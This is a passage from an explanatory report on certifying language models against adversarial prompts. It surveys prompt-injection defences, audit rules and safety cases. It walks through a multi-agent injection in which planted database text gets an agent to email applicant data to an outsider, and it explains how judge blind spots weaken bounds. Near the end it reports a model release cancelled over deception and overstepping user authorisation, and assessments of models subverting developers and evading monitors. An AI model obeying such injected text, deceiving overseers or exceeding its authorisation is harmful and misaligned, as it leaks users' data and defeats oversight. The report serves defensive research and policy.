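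The zeros also depend on how attacks were counted and data was labelled. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks. Costa and colleagues removed such cases after inspecting them, on the grounds that the software had blocked the call, that the policy allowed the action, or that the attack had only altered text. This is reasonable for measuring policy violations, but a user who receives altered text might still call the attack successful. The researchers also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one benchmark attack used it, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

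Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, using a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. They set no security policies, so the results measure only control-flow integrity. Each percentage is the attack success rate over 949 cases.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
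| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. GPT-5 Mini had also resisted a fixed attack every time before Nasr and colleagues used adaptive search. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on which attacks the benchmark includes.

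On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing the data, so it could not add steps that the data made necessary.

### Where the guarantees stop

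When each agent used CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded exploited the connection between agents. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent did not follow the instruction, but it copied the summary containing it into a request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added the email to its program. The group violated control-flow integrity even though each agent satisfied it. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

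Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can also leave a value tagged as trusted even though untrusted data decided whether the program changed it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. FIDES has a related limit by design. It controls which data goes into a tool call, but someone who observes the sequence of calls may infer something about the private data that influenced that sequence.

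In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) studies such details with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The paper compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the imaginary agent would not. This definition allows a calendar assistant to tell people when its user is free, because that is its job.

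Dongol proves that an agent meets this definition if the software withdraws every tool that an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. Withdrawing the tools later is not enough, because an injected call could come first.

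Asking the user for permission can also fail. Suppose Alice approves a reply, but her approval allows the next message whatever it contains. An injected call can use up the approval to send private data. If Alice approves the exact text, this attack fails, but an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matches her reply. The proofs cover only leaks, so they don't rule out an injection that deletes files without revealing anything.

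### The trade between generality and guarantee

Dongol notes that an agent is trivially secure by the paper's definition if the software blocks every tool call it makes. Useful systems have to accept either less certainty that they are secure or a narrower range of things they can do.

Systems with these guarantees should regain some of their lost usefulness as models improve, because better models write better plans. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. The guarantee stays the same because it doesn't depend on the model. Checking plans before they run can also help. Nikolaou and colleagues test each CaMeL program against rules such as "never isolate a computer without approval" and return any violation to the planning model so it can repair the program.

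Another part of the loss in usefulness comes from the tasks themselves. In AgentDojo's banking and Slack environments, more than 40% of tasks require the agent to see some data before it can decide what to do. Many banking tasks ask it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. If an attacker can edit the file, software that checks only where text came from cannot distinguish the real instructions from malicious ones, so the developer has to either block the task or trust the file.

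Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences rely on current language models. A guarantee is even harder to give for a general chatbot, because the harm is in the text itself and the user may be the attacker. Restricting the chatbot's tools does not prevent this harm, and a chatbot limited to certain topics would no longer be general. That leaves filters that judge meaning, and there are impossibility results for some kinds of filter.

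Many products do not need that much generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues choose different restrictions for each of ten applications. One is a car dealer's customer service chatbot, which a customer might try to talk into offering a large discount. The model turns the customer's request into a database search, and the software then deletes the request before the model writes its reply. The customer's arguments can still affect what the model searches for, but they are no longer in its input when it quotes a price.

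## What a certification scheme would need, and what audits check today

A car dealer can check its chatbot's guarantee by reading the software that deletes the customer's request, but a hospital that buys a general assistant has to rely on someone else's check. For aircraft and medical devices, a public authority decides what evidence is enough and which later changes need new approval. No comparable authority seems to exist yet for language models and adversarial prompts.

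### Terms to settle before a proof can count

A certifying body would need a written definition of harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed ways this could happen, but information does not count if people can find it in substantially similar form outside a foundation model.

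A judge that reads only the response cannot apply this definition, because doing so requires information about what else is publicly available. The certifier could instead use a stricter judge that flags all detailed weapons instructions, whether public or not. If this judge flags every response that the legal definition covers, a bound on flagged responses is also a bound on harmful ones. But a certified system would then have to refuse some material that anyone can find in a library.

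The threat model would have to specify how long prompts can be, whether they can include files or images, and how many turns a conversation can have. It would also have to state whether attackers may combine answers from several accounts, as they do with mosaic prompts.

The certifier would have to identify the exact system: the weights, the developer's hidden instructions, the filters and their thresholds, the decoding settings, the length cap, and the software that connects these parts. Because decoding settings can greatly change jailbreak rates, a provider that lets customers choose them would need a certificate that covers every setting it offers.

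The tolerated failure rate depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose the certifier accepts a 1% chance that an attacker with one account ever gets a harmful response, and the provider limits each account to 1,000 requests. The certificate then needs a $p$ of about $10^{-5}$ per response. An attacker with 100 accounts would have up to a 63% chance of getting one.

The access a certifier needs depends on the method. Sampling requires only sending prompts and reading responses, BEAVER requires next-token probabilities, and bound propagation requires the weights. A developer that won't hand over its weights could let the certifier run the verifier on the developer's premises. The certifier could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight files so that an inspector could later check whether the deployed model is the certified one.

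Developers update their systems often, so the certifier would also need a rule for when an update voids a certificate. A sensible rule would void the certificate when an update changes something its proof depends on.

| Guarantee | What it depends on | Still valid with a new main model? |
|---|---|---|
| BEAVER's bounds for one prompt | Main model, decoding settings, judge | No |
| Statistical certificate | Whole system, judge, distribution of prompts | No |
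| Erasing up to 20 tokens and checking each version | Safety filter | Yes |
| VALID's bound on off-topic text | Guide model, threshold, number of attempts | Yes |
| CaMeL's control over tool calls | Interpreter, tags, policies | Yes |

A statistical certificate can also become invalid without any update to the model, because the prompts people send may change. The last three guarantees are easier to maintain, but each covers a narrower property than harmlessness.

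When the US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a plan for future software changes, and changes within that plan do not need a new application. A certifier of language models could similarly let a developer replace, without recertification, any part that the proof does not rely on.

### How a judge's mistakes weaken a bound

Suppose a certificate proves that, for every prompt in the threat model, the probability of a response that the judge flags is at most 1%. The judge is known to miss 2% of harmful responses. If $h(x)$ is the true probability of a harmful response to prompt $x$, the judge flags at least 98% of that probability, so $0.98\,h(x) \le 0.01$ and $h(x)$ is at most 1.02%. In general,

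$$h(x) \le \frac{p}{1 - m(x)}$$

where $m(x)$ is the judge's miss rate on harmful responses to that particular prompt, with each response weighted by its probability.

An increase from 1% to 1.02% hardly matters, but the formula requires the miss rate for each prompt, and a tester would normally measure the 2% as an average over a collection of responses. Suppose 2% of the harmful responses in the collection are in a letter-shift code, and the judge misses all of those and no others. If an attacker's prompt asks for every answer in that code, the miss rate for that prompt is 100%. The table shows how a certified bound of 1% changes as the miss rate rises.

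| Miss rate for the attacker's prompt | Bound on truly harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% or more | 100% |

A worst-case certificate therefore needs the judge's worst-case miss rate, which nobody can measure by sampling. A red team could search for harmful responses that the judge misses, but as with any failed attack, finding none would not prove that none exist.

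A certificate can also mislead if the developer uses the certifier's judge as a filter. Suppose the model alone gives a harmful response to some prompt half the time, and the filter blocks everything the judge flags. If the judge misses 2% of those harmful responses, one attempt in 100 delivers a harmful response. Yet the judge flags none of the delivered responses, so a certificate with $p = 0$ would be formally correct. The certifier needs a different judge from the one in the filter, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

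Even the average miss rate takes many labeled responses to estimate precisely. If people label 100 responses as harmful and the judge misses two of them, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the miss rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. With 20 misses in 1,000, it runs from 1.2% to 3.1%.

A judge's false alarms limit how low a certified bound can go. If the judge flags 1% of the harmless responses to a prompt, even a perfectly safe system can't get a bound below 1% for that prompt. To certify $p = 10^{-5}$, a certifier needs a judge with fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 responses.

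### Proof, testing and argument in aviation

Aviation authorities accept a failure that could destroy an airliner only if it is extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli explained why testing cannot confirm such a rate for software, and the authorities do not ask developers to confirm it that way. Instead, they accept DO-178C, a standard that assigns each program a level based on how much damage its failure could do and requires more evidence at higher levels.

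Most of this evidence comes from reviews and tests. Developers write detailed requirements and test the program against them. At the highest level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some of the testing.

Concluding that an aircraft is safe enough because its program meets the requirements still takes an argument. That argument relies on the requirements being right and on past experience that a strict process leaves few serious errors.

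Language models fit this approach badly. Engineers can trace each part of an aircraft program to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do the same for a model's billions of learned weights. However, the filters, interpreters and permission checks around a model are ordinary software, and a certifier could hold them to a standard of this kind now. Such testing should find faults like the one that let participants in Anthropic's 2025 exercise receive up to 128 extra tokens.

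### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers start with a broad claim and break it into smaller claims that they can test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a safety case whose main claim is that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of large-scale harm from misuse above some threshold.

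This format can hold several kinds of evidence at once. For a chatbot that must not help with biological weapons, a developer might combine claims like these:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix of up to 20 tokens gets a request that the filter recognises past it | Proof | Attackers may reword the request instead |
| Fewer than 0.1% of responses to last month's attack traffic were harmful | 3,000 sampled responses with no failures | New attacks may differ |
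| An expert needs at least seven hours to find a universal jailbreak | Red teaming | There may be a quicker method |
| The developer can notice and repair a new weakness within a month | Monitoring and practice drills | Monitors may miss the attack |

A proof that a model resists 20-token suffixes doesn't cover reworded requests. If most of the risk comes from reworded requests, replacing a good suffix test with that proof barely changes the overall risk. The developer would gain more from a better estimate of how long an expert needs to jailbreak the model, even though that estimate will never be a proof.

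The last claim matters because a safety case can allow for safeguards that sometimes fail. The published example uses a reaction time of one month, which it describes as an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's own conservative estimate. This approach assumes the developer can change the deployed system, so it would not work for weights people have already downloaded.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two forms of misuse safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to cause severe harm, citing poor results on representative tasks. Such a model does not need a jailbreak certificate, because a successful jailbreak would help an attacker little. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards and is where a certificate about adversarial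 prompts would belong.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning that require a safety case, or structured safety argument, before a frontier training run begins, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

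The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so they do not address whether a released chatbot withstands its users' prompts. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability.

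By November, OpenAI was applying some of this beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, the company relies heavily on monitoring and on *sandboxing*, which means running the model in an isolated environment. To test the isolation, the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they shouldn't be able to.

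Internal review can stop a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want the central argument to be a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. It also argues that developers should have to produce evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety once the system passes some threshold of risk or capability.

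The proposal describes a family of methods with the following parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

CaMeL resembles a small system of this type. Its world model covers only how tool calls handle data, its specification is the set of security policies, and its interpreter enforces them. The guarantee is possible because software can represent everything the guarantee depends on.

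For a general chatbot, the world model would have to cover the people who read its answers. Proving that an explanation of how a toxin works will not contribute to a death requires predicting who asks, what they already know and what they do next. If the world model leaves something out, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is correct. A cautious world model could allow for many kinds of reader, but as with wide intervals in network verification, the more possibilities it includes, the fewer useful answers the verifier can approve.

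The specification is similarly difficult, because someone has to define "acceptable" mathematically. The verifier would also have to handle far larger models than current methods can. The paper argues that its research directions could plausibly overcome such problems and produce systems that remain competitive with unverified ones. That seems more plausible for systems with narrow tasks, such as controlling equipment, than for systems that hold open-ended conversations.

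The idea that developers should have to show their models are safe has gained support, but without a requirement for formal proof. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this, and outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published because they come from the company's internal code.

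### What current rules require

The rules below ask for tests, audits or internal controls. None of them requires a mathematical proof that a model withstands adversarial prompts.

| Rule | Legal force | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding on large developers, with audits from 2028 | A published safety framework and a yearly audit of compliance |
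| California SB 813 | No duty on developers to undergo an audit | A state process for designating expert auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from 2029 | Registration and independence |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator |

The EU AI Act deals most directly with adversarial prompts. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it does not set a maximum success rate for attacks.

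OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles models covered by the EU act and by California's earlier law on frontier AI. It cites the international standard ISO 42001 as an influence. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so meeting it does not show how robust a particular model is. Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but it does not require anyone to verify a language model.

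Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of the US states with frontier AI safety laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois act applies its audit requirement to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations. From 2028, these companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use third parties to check those safeguards.

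The yearly audit checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and assesses its internal controls. If a developer's framework promises 200 hours of red teaming before each release, an auditor can check whether the red team worked 200 hours, but a developer that promises only 20 hours can comply with 20. The act sets no minimum amount of testing and no maximum jailbreak rate, so a developer could pass the audit with a system that an expert can break in ten minutes.

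The act gives auditors considerable access. The developer must show them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Because the access is for a compliance audit, an auditor who wanted the weights to run a verifier might have trouble showing that the audit required them.

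The Illinois General Assembly also left it largely to developers to decide which updates require a new public report. A substantially modified model needs one, but each company's framework describes how the company decides what counts as substantial.

The act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that advertised a safety proof it knew to be invalid would probably violate this rule.

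Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, but not a jailbreak that produced dangerous instructions and hurt nobody. A certifier therefore could not use the reports to count jailbreaks and compare the total with a certified failure rate.

California took a different approach with two laws that the governor signed on September 9, 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. Developers do not have to hire these organizations, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the law as a voluntary framework. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified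 standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

An earlier draft went further and would have created a commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards", according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The signed law has the agency convene working groups to help identify standards. These groups could in principle recommend certified bounds, though the law does not direct or encourage them to do so.

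The second law regulates auditors. From 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only people on a public register may sell or carry out certain AI audits, and they must follow independence rules. SB 813 defines these "covered" audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor can therefore be registered and independent without testing a model against adversarial prompts.

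Federal requirements are voluntary. Newsday (2026) reports on an executive order that lets the government vet the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

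The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Two companies could each pass an outside assessment with different judges, threat models and amounts of testing, which would make the results hard to compare. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi.

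### What outside assessors examine

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each assessment needs, they will have access to internal resources such as model checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. This is much closer to the access a certifier would need than an ordinary customer's ability to send prompts.

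The initial assessments focus on training and internal use, and the main concern is what a model might do against its developer's wishes. Apollo's part is the easiest to compare with a certificate, because it consists of four explicit claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
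- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The second claim can be true even if some untried prompt would bring out subversion. The third concerns past behaviour, and its strength depends on how much of that behaviour the monitors recorded and recognised. The fourth is closest to a worst-case claim because it concerns reasoning that may not have occurred yet. Apollo's six-person team has four months to examine all the claims.

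Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can assess. If a finding comes from a conversation with an employee, Apollo needs independent evidence or formal confirmation from OpenAI before publishing it.

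thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the agreements fall short of a pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. He had promised embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The difference would matter for certification, because an assessor who sees only what the developer considers relevant may never learn about a setting, a filter exception or an older model version that the certificate ought to cover.
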